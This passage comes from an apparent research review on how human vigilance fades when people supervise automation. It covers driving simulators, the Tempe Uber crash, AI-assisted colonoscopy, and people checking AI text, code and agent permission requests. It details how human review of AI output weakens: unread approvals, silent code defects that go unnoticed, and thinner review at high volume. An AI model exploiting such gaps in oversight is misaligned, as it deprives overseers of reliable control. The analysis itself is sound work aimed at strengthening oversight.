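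She has to know p to apply this rule, and if she estimates it from her own experience she will tend to guess too low, because she doesn't see the errors she misses. Suppose 2% of answers are wrong. If she reads carefully and catches 80% of the errors, she finds one in 1.6% of answers, and if she takes that as the error rate, she will rightly keep checking. If she skims and catches 30%, she finds one in only 0.6%, which is below the threshold, so she would conclude that skimming was justified. A policy that would be reasonable with accurate information can therefore lead to complacency, even if she never decides to be careless.

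A short run of good answers is also weak evidence that a model is reliable. If 2% of its answers are wrong, there is still about a 13% chance that the next 100 will all be correct. A checker who relaxed after 100 correct answers in a row would quite often do so while the model still needed full checks.

### Hazards that an automated car can't detect

Driving can test whether attention fades when trust plays little part. In a partly automated car, software steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over if something goes wrong, which may happen without warning from the software. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, had people watch for hazards for 40 minutes in a simulated automated car. Their reactions slowed, and they detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than the beginning, according to Space Daily's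 *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). They also rated the task as demanding and stressful.

The same researchers then tested 60 students with driving licences to find out why. The simulated car kept to its lane at 60 miles an hour on a straight road in fog, and every two or four seconds it came to a car waiting at a junction. About one in 19 of these cars stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane, and the drivers had to press a button when they saw one. The waiting cars appeared alternately on the left and right for half of the drivers, and on an unpredictable side for the rest.

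Detection fell by up to 21% over the 40 minutes, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019). The drop came between the first and second ten minutes, and detection then levelled off, much as it did in Mackworth's clock test. False alarms also fell, which suggests that participants became stricter about calling a car dangerous, perhaps because the practice drive had contained almost twice the share of dangerous cars.

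This decline is better evidence of a vigilance decrement than of misplaced trust. The experimenters had made it the driver's job to find the dangerous cars because the automation could not detect them. Rice Magazine's *Attention Drivers* describes drivers as becoming complacent, but a driver who loses concentration while looking for hazards that only she can detect isn't relying on the automation to find them.

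Greenlee and his colleagues concluded that the drivers were overloaded rather than bored, because they caught fewer hazards when cars came faster or on an unpredictable side. This counts against boredom as the only cause. But depletion theory also predicts that detection will decline more steeply during the drive when demands are heavier. The faster pace lowered detection over the whole drive, but the analysis found no clear sign of a steeper decline under heavier demands. With only 15 drivers in each combination of pace and predictability, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in steepness.

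These drivers' detection fell even though they had no second task, whereas people who only had to watch gauges in the cockpit simulation did well. This may be because a faulty gauge stayed off-centre for up to ten seconds, while each parked car was visible for only about a third of a second. Hazards on real roads and AI answers usually stay in view for longer, so the 21% and 30% drops in detections over 40 minutes probably won't apply exactly to real drivers or people checking AI output.

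The experiments do show why telling people to stay alert is a weak safeguard. In Rice University's *Warning* (2019), Greenlee says that drivers must be ready to take over until automated systems can respond in all situations, but that his research shows drivers aren't ready and become less so over time.

Outside the laboratory, drivers can also stop watching and do something else. *Effect of NDRTs on Driver Behaviour Patterns During Silent Automation Failures* (NDRTs are non-driving-related tasks, such as using a phone) describes observations that drivers were distracted more often when automation was on, particularly by phones and satellite navigation. It suggests that they may want to relieve boredom or may trust the system enough to think looking away is safe. Visual Expert, a consultant's website on human perception, says studies almost universally find that people respond more slowly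 after longer periods of automated driving. It also predicts that complacency will be worse in cars that ask less of the driver, although most of the studies it discusses tested cars that need constant supervision.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator behind the wheel whose job was to watch the road and intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its findings in 2019.

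The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian and didn't predict her path. Uber had also set the manufacturer's emergency braking to be disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. The operator was looking down for most of the last few seconds and looked up about a second before the crash. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the collision.

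The crash is poor evidence that people's vigilance fades over time, because investigators found that the operator's phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, long enough for vigilance to decline in laboratory studies, but that decline occurs in people who are watching. Someone who isn't looking at the road is as likely to miss a pedestrian in the first minute as in the nineteenth.

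Complacency more plausibly explains why she felt able to look away. She had driven the route many times, and the car had usually handled it. The investigators criticised Uber for lacking an adequate way to deal with complacency among its operators. But a video of her looking at a phone can't show whether she trusted the car, was bored or wanted to watch something.

Uber's design of the job made distraction more likely and harder to catch. Some months earlier, the company had cut the operators in each car from two to one, so nobody was there to notice that she had stopped watching. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. The board included her distraction in the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators as contributing factors.

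On this evidence, distraction was the immediate human failure, and poor job design allowed it to continue. A company that has one person approve AI answers alone all day could make the same mistake in job design. It may log how long each answer stayed open and whether the reviewer opened the source document, but the log will protect customers only if someone looks at it before a serious error gets through.

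## Colonoscopy from morning to afternoon, with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a person does the searching and software can point out growths she may have missed, whereas the operator in Tempe supervised a machine that did the driving. Researchers have measured how much people find at different times of day with and without this software, so we can ask whether AI changes how well people keep checking over a working day.

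### The examination and the detection rate

An endoscopist, usually a doctor but sometimes a specialist nurse, passes a flexible tube with a camera through the patient's large intestine to its far end. She then slowly withdraws the tube while looking at the lining on a screen. She mainly looks for adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer, and can usually remove them on the spot. A laboratory examines the tissue to confirm what it was.

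The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which an endoscopist finds at least one confirmed adenoma. *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Association Between Time* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that each percentage-point increase in this rate is associated with a 3% lower risk of a cancer appearing between examinations.

This rate differs from a hit rate because nobody knows how many adenomas were there to find. Suppose 40% of patients have an adenoma and the endoscopist finds at least one in 75% of those patients, so her detection rate is 30%. If it drops to 27% in the afternoon, she may be missing more, or perhaps only 36% of the afternoon's patients had an adenoma. The rate also leaves out some misses, since finding one of a patient's three adenomas counts as much as finding all three. Endoscopists may miss up to 27% of growths, according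 to Gimeno-García, Hernández-Pérez and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Colonoscopy*.

Endoscopists miss a growth either because they don't recognise it on the screen or because it stays out of view, for example behind a fold they passed too quickly. Closer attention to the screen helps only with the first kind of miss.

### Evidence for and against a decline

In one study, endoscopists who worked all day found adenomas in 26.1% of morning examinations and 21.0% of afternoon ones. *Study links physician fatigue to inaccurate colonoscopy reads* (Becker's ASC) reports that their colleagues on half-day schedules had a rate of about 27% at either time. Because the half-day group's rate did not fall in the afternoon, the comparison suggests that the decline came from the hours already worked rather than the time of day.

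Another study that Lu and colleagues cite found that polyp detection fell by 4.6% with each passing hour. If that loss compounded, detection would be about a quarter lower after six hours. But polyps include harmless growths as well as adenomas, so some of those missed may not have mattered.

Other studies contradict both results. In *Adenoma detection rate is not influenced by full day blocks*, which covered 3,085 patients, endoscopists who had worked since the morning found adenomas in 35% of their afternoon examinations, compared with 32% for those who worked only in the afternoon. The difference could be due to chance. *Colonoscopic polyp detection rate is stable throughout the workday* reports a similar result that includes evening sessions.

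*Endoscopist Fatigue Estimates and Colonoscopic Adenoma Detection in a Large Community-Based Setting* (Lee, Jensen and colleagues, 2017) analysed 76,445 examinations by 126 specialists. The odds of finding an adenoma were almost the same in the afternoon as in the morning (odds ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.03). Even at the bottom of that interval, a detection rate of 30% in the morning would fall only to about 29% in the afternoon. The number of procedures already done that day made no difference either, but the typical list had only six, so the study is weaker evidence about very long days.

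*Proximal Sessile Serrated Adenomas Are More Prevalent in Caucasians* (Parikh, Muthukuru and colleagues, 2017), a study of more than 100,000 screening examinations, reports that afternoon examinations were 1.14 times as likely as morning ones to find advanced lesions. It is more likely that afternoon patients had more lesions than that endoscopists were better at spotting them. Differences between patients could equally explain some of the declines in other studies.

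English bowel cancer screening reduces this problem because everyone who has a colonoscopy has already had a positive stool test. *Colonoscopic factors associated with adenoma detection in a national colorectal cancer screening* (Lee, Rees and colleagues, 2014) also adjusted for age, sex, smoking and other characteristics of 31,088 patients. Endoscopists found adenomas in 47.1% of examinations that started in the first half of a morning or afternoon session and 45.5% of those that started in the second half. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.94 (interval 0.90 to 0.99). But the researchers chose to divide the day this way after exploring the same data and seeing the pattern, so the evidence is weaker than the interval implies.

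Kim and Kim (2021), in *When should we perform colonoscopy to increase the adenoma detection rate?*, describe analyses that pooled the earlier studies and found no overall difference in adenoma detection between morning and afternoon, though one of these analyses found fewer polyps in the afternoon. The evidence as a whole is consistent with a small average decline, perhaps one or two percentage points, but not with a general drop of five.

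### Bowel preparation, hurry and lost sleep

Poor bowel preparation, rather than the endoscopist, probably explains some of the decline in individual studies. Patients take a laxative to empty the bowel beforehand, and those with afternoon appointments often arrive less well prepared, which makes adenomas harder to see. Kim and Kim report that the difference between morning and afternoon disappeared in studies where patients split the laxative into two doses or where researchers adjusted for how clean the bowel was.

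Physicians may also find fewer adenomas late in the day because they hurry. Marcondes, Gourevitch and colleagues (2018), in *Adenoma Detection Rate Falls at the End of the Day*, studied 86,624 examinations by 131 physicians. The detection rate was 29.9% for the first four examinations of the day, 30.2% for the next four and 27.2% from the ninth onwards. The time spent withdrawing the camera fell from 11.6 minutes in the first examination to 9.6 in the ninth, so Marcondes and colleagues suspect rushing rather than fatigue. But only physicians with long lists reach a ninth examination, and they may work faster all day, so part of the drop could be due to differences between physicians.

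*Delays in colonoscopy start time are associated with reductions in adenoma detection* (2020) also fits the idea that time pressure matters, since an endoscopist who is running late has a reason to hurry. But hurrying doesn't explain everything, because in the English data detection fell slightly over the day while withdrawal times stayed level.

The distinction affects what an employer should do. A tired endoscopist needs rest, while a hurried one needs fewer patients or longer appointments. Likewise, if someone checking AI answers stops opening the source documents at five o'clock because she still has 40 answers to check, a break will only leave her less time for them.

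Losing sleep seems to harm detection more than working in the afternoon does. Kim and Kim describe a study in which adenoma detection was 24% lower when the endoscopist had performed an emergency procedure the night before. Being on call without performing an emergency procedure made no difference.

### What AI adds

Detection software analyses the camera's video during the examination and outlines anything that looks like a polyp. The endoscopist decides whether it is one. Gimeno-García and colleagues call such software "a second set of eyes". Trials in which patients have two examinations in succession can estimate how much the first examination missed, and *Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis* reports that the software reduced those misses.

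Four studies let us compare AI's benefit earlier and later in the day. Lu and colleagues reanalysed two randomised trials at a hospital in Wuhan, with 1,780 patients. Some endoscopists had detection software, some had software that monitored how fast they withdrew the camera and warned them about areas they might have skipped, and some had both. The analysis counted examinations as late if they ended after 11 a.m. in the morning session or after 3 p.m. in the afternoon session.

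Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues (2025), in *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, studied 795 patients at four Danish centres, which alternated between two weeks with AI and two weeks without. This is called quasi-randomisation, because whether a patient got AI depended on the date rather than on chance. Vilkoite, Tolmanis and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of an Artificial Intelligence Method of Improving the Diagnosis*, randomly assigned 400 patients in Riga to colonoscopy with or without AI, but only two doctors took part.

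The fourth study is a conference abstract from Montreal, *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* (Huang, Michal and colleagues, 2026). It covers 1,700 examinations in routine care, 880 of them with AI, and compares the first three procedures on an endoscopist's list with later ones. The table gives the adenoma detection rates, with the two doctors' results combined for Riga.

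| | Without AI, earlier | Without AI, later | With AI, earlier | With AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues (early or late in a session) | 13.7% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 22.1% |
| Lagström and colleagues (before or after noon) | 46.7% | 46.3% | 57.7% | 61.9% |
| Vilkoite and colleagues (before or after 1 p.m.) | 24.0% | 17.6% | 32.0% | 28.7% |
| Huang and colleagues (procedures 1 to 3, or later) | 39.4% | 40.9% | 49.9% | 39.9% |

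In Wuhan, AI seems to have prevented a steep decline. It raised detection by about 9 percentage points early in a session and 16 points late in one. The trials assigned AI at random, so the comparison between AI and no AI is fair at both times. The decline itself is less certain, because patients in late sessions were slightly younger and less often there for screening, and the late rate without AI is based on only 15 patients with an adenoma out of 263.

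Whether AI keeps detection steady may also depend on the kind of software. With detection software alone, the rate fell from 25.3% to 14.7%, although with only 268 patients this could be due to chance. With the speed monitor alone it went from 19.5% to 20.0%, and with both it rose from 27.8% to 35.4%. The flat overall rate is therefore largely due to the speed monitor, which made endoscopists slow down and look again at what they had skipped. This is at least as consistent with hurry causing the decline as with fading attention.

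Without AI, the Danish endoscopists did no worse in the afternoon than in the morning, so there was no decline for AI to prevent. AI added 11.0 points before noon and 15.6 points after. The 4.6-point difference could easily be due to chance, since its 95% margin of error is roughly 14 points either way. In Riga the gains were about 8 and 11 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

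AI also led the Danish endoscopists to remove more harmless growths. Adenomas found per examination rose from 1.11 to 1.35 and other growths from 0.47 to 0.58, both increases of slightly more than a fifth. Most of the additional adenomas were 5 millimetres or smaller, and adenomas that small are less likely to become cancer than large ones.

### Did the Montreal endoscopists ignore the alerts?

The benefit of AI disappeared later in the day only in Montreal. Huang and colleagues suggest that the cause was alert fatigue, in which people respond less to warnings after receiving many, particularly when most are false.

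Detection software produces many false alerts. Gimeno-García and colleagues cite a study that found a median of 27 per examination, caused by things like bubbles, folds and remaining stool. If an examination also contains about two real growths, as in the Danish trial, then roughly 14 out of 15 alerts are false. By her fourth patient, an endoscopist would have dismissed about 80. Each takes her only 0.2 seconds on average, but a habit of dismissing alerts that quickly could lead her to dismiss a real adenoma too.

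If endoscopists stopped responding to alerts, their detection rate should return to what it is without AI. In Montreal it did, with rates of 39.9% with AI and 40.9% without. But nobody counted how many correct alerts the endoscopists ignored, so alert fatigue remains an inference. Huang and colleagues point out that each extra minute of examination added less to detection with AI than without it, but this was already true early in the day, so it isn't evidence that the alerts lost their effect.

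This was routine care rather than a randomised trial, so the patients examined with AI later in the day may have had fewer adenomas than those examined earlier. But detection without AI stayed level, so the mix of patients would have to have changed mainly in the AI group.

Chance is harder to dismiss. AI appeared to add 10.5 points early in the day and to subtract 1 point later, a difference of 11.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for that difference, calculated from the published intervals, runs from about −1 to 24 points. Because it includes zero, the data don't quite rule out that AI helped equally throughout the day, even though the fall within the AI group was statistically significant. The other three studies found gains at least as large later in the day, which makes chance more plausible. They mostly divided the day by the clock rather than by the number of procedures, but the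 Montreal pattern also appeared when Huang and colleagues divided it by the clock.

To settle the question, researchers could record every alert and have specialists review the video of those that endoscopists dismissed. If alert fatigue caused the drop, endoscopists would dismiss a growing share of correct alerts as the day went on. If differences between patients caused it, there would be fewer correct alerts, but endoscopists would accept the same share of them. The reviewers would have to judge the alerts independently of the endoscopists' decisions. In the Riga trial, an alert counted as false whenever the endoscopist didn't confirm a polyp, so a correct alert would have counted as false if a tired doctor dismissed it.

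### A second pair of eyes or the thing being checked

Suppose an endoscopist finds a share h of adenomas herself, the software marks a share a of those she would have missed, and she acts on a share r of these correct marks. Together they find

h + (1 − h) × a × r

of the adenomas. If h is 70% and a is 80%, they find 94% when she acts on every correct mark and 82% when she acts on half. If she ignores them all, she still finds 70%, as long as she searches as carefully as before.

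The formula for someone checking AI answers has no second term, because the AI produced the errors and only her own search can find them. If her h falls from 70% to 35%, the share of errors that reach customers rises from 30% to 65%. An endoscopist who loses interest in a second pair of eyes gives up the extra help, but when a checker loses interest in AI output, there is no other check on it.

The endoscopist's 70% isn't guaranteed either, because she may search less when she has help. Gimeno-García and colleagues describe an experiment with colonoscopy videos in which viewers' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the software was on, and viewers at every level of experience mistook more normal tissue for polyps. If relying on the software lowered h to 50%, she and the software would still find 90% of adenomas as long as she acted on every correct mark. If she then began to ignore the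 marks, she would find only 50%, fewer than the 70% she would have found without the software.

Some colonoscopy software also classifies the growths it outlines, which puts the endoscopist in a position closer to that of someone checking AI answers. The Danish system labelled each growth it marked as "adenoma", "non-adenoma" or "no prediction". If an outline is wrong, she loses a moment or removes a harmless growth. But automation bias can lead her to accept a wrong "non-adenoma" label and leave the growth in place, so that the patient keeps an adenoma she had already seen.

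Hospitals could save money by relying on such labels and no longer sending very small growths to the laboratory, but that would also remove the independent check that shows when a label is wrong. The Danish trial didn't test how well endoscopists recognize wrong labels, because they removed nearly every growth, whatever its label, and the laboratory identified it. A trial could test this by asking endoscopists to commit to a decision about each growth before removing it, then comparing how often they accepted wrong labels in the morning and in the afternoon.

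## Checking text, code and actions produced by AI

Researchers have begun to study people who check AI output, mostly in sessions far shorter than a working day. Comparing this task with the work of radar operators, screeners and radiologists helps show how well the findings on those groups apply to people who check AI output.

### How close is this to a vigilance task?

The table compares Mackworth's clock test with reading AI answers and with approving an AI agent's actions. An agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. Some agents ask a person for permission before certain steps.

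| | Clock test | Reading AI answers | Approving an agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | One jump a second | Up to the checker, within her quota | The agent waits for a reply |
| What she judges | The length of one jump | A whole answer, often against a source | One command or change |
| Share of targets | About 1% at most | Depends on the model and the subject | Depends on the agent and the task |
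| Knowledge needed | One simple rule | The subject and the company's policy | What the command will do |
| Feedback | None in the basic test | Late, if a customer complains | Quick if something breaks, otherwise late or never |

The findings on rare targets should apply to checking AI output, because people who check it decide for themselves when to move on, as airport screeners do. The findings on hurrying and automation complacency should also apply.

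The steep early drop in performance seen in laboratory vigilance tests is less likely when people check AI answers that stay on the screen. Permission requests more closely resemble the clock test, because they can be short, frequent and nearly always harmless, and each needs only a key press.

The largest difference from a vigilance task is that checking AI output takes more knowledge of the subject. A checker who lacks that knowledge can read a wrong answer with full attention and still approve it, and a break won't help her. A missed error is a failure of vigilance only if she would have caught it when she was paying attention.

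### Does accuracy fall during a session?

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, asked 504 people to read short pieces of news, some written by people and some by language models, and to rate on sliders whether each was fake and whether a machine had written it. Their accuracy at detecting fake news fell from 71.2% over the first ten pieces to 60.9% over pieces 21 to 30. Their accuracy at telling human from machine writing stayed at about 56%. Half of the judgements took 34 seconds or less. At 34 seconds each, 30 pieces would take about 17 minutes, roughly as long as a short laboratory vigil.

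People dropping out could explain the fall in accuracy. The 504 participants made only 2,438 judgements, or about five each. If everyone judged at least one piece, at most 96 people can have reached the 21st. If those who stayed were less accurate from the start, the average would fall without anyone getting worse. If the more accurate people stayed instead, the true decline was larger than reported. Loth and colleagues call the result exploratory and leave an analysis that accounts for dropout to future work.

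They also suggest that fatigue affects judgements about truth more than judgements about authorship, although people were hardly better than chance at recognising machine-written text and so had little accuracy to lose. If guessing gives 50%, accuracy on fake news fell from 21 points above chance to 11, a loss of about half. A similar proportional loss on authorship would have been only three points, which would be easy to miss.

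Accuracy seemed steady in another experiment, but that result is also weak. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, showed 251 judges pairs of opinion pieces and asked which one a human had written, although both writers had had access to the same chatbot. The only planned difference was that one writer in each pair had been warned that software would scan the text for AI. Judges chose the unwarned writer's piece 45.87% of the time in the first third of their session, 45.74% in the middle third and 46.03% in the last.

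These percentages don't measure accuracy, because most pairs had no correct answer. Judges also averaged only eight pairs each, so a typical session ended before fatigue was likely. And their choices were so close to chance that the comparison could hardly have revealed a decline. If judges had guessed blindly in the last third, the figure would have moved by only four points, which is less than the margin of error of about five points for comparing thirds of about 670 choices each.

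The two experiments don't show whether people get worse at checking AI text within half an hour, let alone over a day.

### Experts and planted errors

Planted errors give a clearer measure of how many mistakes people catch. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 experts with teaching experience rate 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. In a second round, the experts saw an AI system's score and reasoning for each quality, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own rating. The researchers had made some of the AI's scores at least two points too high or too low on a five-point scale. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

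The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. If disagreement counts as a flag, d′ is about 1.13 and c is about 0.72, so the experts had only moderate sensitivity and were reluctant to object. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, they would have caught about 71% of the errors but also objected to about 29% of the correct scores. They actually caught 29% of the scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

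The experts revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases with a correct AI score. This doesn't mean that they ignored errors they had noticed, because each expert had already rated the video without AI and had no reason to change a sound rating after recognising a bad AI score. A person who checks AI answers for customers usually has no answer of their own to use instead.

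Dong and colleagues did not measure time on task, so we can't tell from the 44% whether the experts got tired. Planted errors were also common, making up about a quarter of the scores in the analysis (26 of 106). If errors had been as rare as in a good model's output, the experts would probably have caught a smaller share of them because of the prevalence effect.

### When people stop checking

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its output without careful evaluation. Participants said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake and when the AI had done well so far. One described checking the system's work at first, then deciding "I can offload this". Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

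Some users deliberately checked less. Others realized only afterwards that they had been checking less, as one did when an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Long conversations with the AI didn't mean that users checked its work carefully either, because a user could keep saying that something didn't work and asking for a fix without ever reading the code.

These accounts fit complacency and the opportunity-cost model better than simple exhaustion, though one participant linked reduced engagement to tiredness. The interviewers asked specifically about lapses, so the answers can't show how common lapses are.

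Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time. But someone who checks one answer in twenty could truthfully say this, and so could someone whose checks rarely find mistakes.

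### Active checks that miss the error

Dissanayake and colleagues then watched 36 people work with a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a visible defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in the last two, it had a silent defect that the tests did not detect. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

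In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. The table shows how far they got with the other 43.

| Furthest step reached | Defects left in the code |
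|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested a relevant requirement, but not the faulty one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 37 of the 43 cases, then, participants had done something beyond the required tests. Most failed because they didn't work out what might be wrong, not because they weren't paying attention. More skilled programmers also did better. Beginners fixed about 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although the beginner and advanced groups had only six or seven people each. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference.

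Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the solutions in which they had left a silent defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but part of that difference must be the time the repair took.

Performance improved during the session, from 10 of 36 silent defects fixed in the first round to 18 of 35 in the second. Participants saw their results between rounds, and one reported checking more thoroughly after learning of a failure. Practice could also have helped. Feedback or practice more than offset any fatigue over these few tasks.

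A visible failure may also sharpen checking for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, compared with 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single correct output may therefore be enough to relax people again. But the 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty, with 8% of defects fixed in the hardest and 75% in the easiest. Overall, participants fixed about the same share of silent defects after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%).

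### Workload and "AI brain fry"

People who work with AI have to assess its output as well as understand the task. According to *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI assistance increased developers' workload when they were trying to understand code, for both short and long pieces and at every level of experience. The paper's explanation is that developers also have to compare the AI's output with their own understanding of the code.

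Responsibility for the result can add to the load. In interviews reported in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), software practitioners said they put extra effort into verifying and justifying AI output because they were accountable for it. One felt that AI had not eased the load at all, partly because being able to do more created pressure to do more.

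In March 2026 a survey of 1,488 workers, led by the consultancy BCG, introduced the term "AI brain fry" for this kind of strain. Harvard Business Review published an article on the survey. The excerpt in beSpacific's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) attributes mental fatigue to some patterns of AI use and says others can help reduce burnout. It describes companies that reward employees for building and overseeing teams of agents, and employees who switch between tools as a result. Such switching is closer to overload than to the monotony of a clock test.

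The headline of Fortune's *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (2026) is stronger than the survey's design supports, because workers described their own condition at a single point in time. Supervising agents may have tired them, but people with demanding jobs may also use the most agents. BCG advises companies on AI, so an independent replication would be useful.

Even if the strain is real, a survey can't measure how many errors tired workers miss. People in sleep experiments underestimated how impaired they were, and people in vigilance studies sometimes report high workload while still performing well. Employers have reason to take complaints of brain fry seriously for health reasons, but they would need to measure accuracy separately.

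### Code review at twice the volume

Software companies keep detailed records of who reviewed what. Developers usually submit a change to a program as a "pull request", which a colleague can comment on and approve before it becomes part of the product.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

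The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The table shows how reviewing changed.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human-written review comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

He and colleagues conclude that the load per reviewer doubled, but they divide all pull requests, including the growing share that no person reviewed, by the number of reviewers. If we count only pull requests with a human review, the load grew by a factor of about 1.6 (3.1 × 0.68/0.89, divided by 1.5), assuming that each request had as many reviewers as before. The median length of the requests also rose from 35 lines to 61.

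The totals suggest that reviewers commented on a smaller share of pull requests because their capacity was limited, not because their attention faded. The share with a human comment roughly halved while the number of pull requests tripled, so the number with a comment rose by about two thirds. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers seem to have kept doing about the same amount of detailed reviewing and approved the extra pull requests without comment.

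Reviewers also don't seem to have been more lenient towards AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-written ones were just as likely as the others to get a human review. They received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

Data from other organisations show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in 224 organisations typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted pull requests than of other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Comments became scarcer for all kinds of code. The last two results suggest that people now review less closely in general, rather than trusting AI-written code more.

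Open-source projects also contain many changes made with AI that show no sign of review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. But a maintainer can read a change carefully without leaving a record, as the first study points out, so these figures don't measure how much code people merged unread.

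As reviews became thinner at the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. The share of pull requests that the company merged was also roughly stable, although it drifted down from 91% to 85%. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. They are weaker evidence against a gradual decline, because developers reverse only the mistakes that somebody notices, and a flaw that a hurried reviewer misses may go unnoticed for months.

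Activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11% over the same period, so some of the work moved into evenings or weekends. But the study tracked reviewing by month rather than by hour, so it can't show whether people reviewed less well later in the day.

### What an approval rate can show

A company can't tell whether its developers are still paying attention from a very high approval rate for an agent's requests alone. Developers who click "yes" without reading will have a high rate, but so will careful developers if nearly all the requests are harmless.

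Let p be the share of requests that a developer should refuse, H the share of those that she does refuse, and F the share of acceptable requests that she refuses by mistake. Then

approval rate = 1 − pH − (1 − p)F

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 20 of them would do damage, such as deleting files the company needs. The table compares four developers.

| What the developer does | Approval rate | Damaging requests approved |
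|---|---|---|
| Reads every request and judges it correctly | 98% | 0 |
| Reads every second request and judges those correctly | 99% | About 10 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 20 |
| Refuses 20 requests at random | 98% | About 20 |

The developer who judges every request correctly has the same approval rate as the one who refuses at random. The rate changes by only two percentage points between perfect care and none, and it would vary more than that between projects because some agents make more mistakes.

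Approving a request unread can also be sensible, for example when the agent only asks to list the files in a folder. Similarly, if the approval rate rises during the day, the developer may have become careless or may have learned which kinds of request are safe. To tell these apart, the company would need to know H, and for that it would need to know which requests were damaging.

Approval time is somewhat more informative. Nobody can check a long script in half a second, so an approval that fast is good evidence that the developer didn't read it. A slow approval is only weak evidence that she did, because she may have been doing something else.

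### An illustration: 60 or 600 outputs a day

The code-review figures suggest that volume could matter more than the hour of the day. In an example with invented numbers, a checker has 420 minutes a day to read AI output, and 2% of the outputs contain an error. With 60 outputs she has 7 minutes for each, and with 600 she has 42 seconds. Her hit rate is 80% at the slower pace and 67% at the faster one, the same rates as in the example that introduced signal detection.

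| Outputs a day | Time for each | Errors in the stream | Hit rate | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7 minutes | 1.2 | 80% | About 0.2 |
| 600 | 42 seconds | 12 | 67% | About 4 |

If she kept her hit rate at 80% with 600 outputs, 2.4 errors would still pass each day, so more than half of the increase comes from volume alone. Tiredness in the afternoon would add fewer errors. If she checked 60 outputs and her hit rate fell from 80% to 67% for the second half of the day, about 0.3 errors would pass instead of 0.2.

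A hit rate of 67% in 42 seconds is probably too generous if the outputs are as long as before. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If 7 minutes give a hit rate of 80%, κ is about 4.35 minutes. In 42 seconds she would then find only about 15% of the errors, and about 10 of the 12 would pass. Even this could be optimistic, since the formula gives her some chance of finding an error immediately, whereas a wrong figure might take two minutes to trace in the source. If the 600 outputs were one-line answers, on the other hand, she might lose very little.

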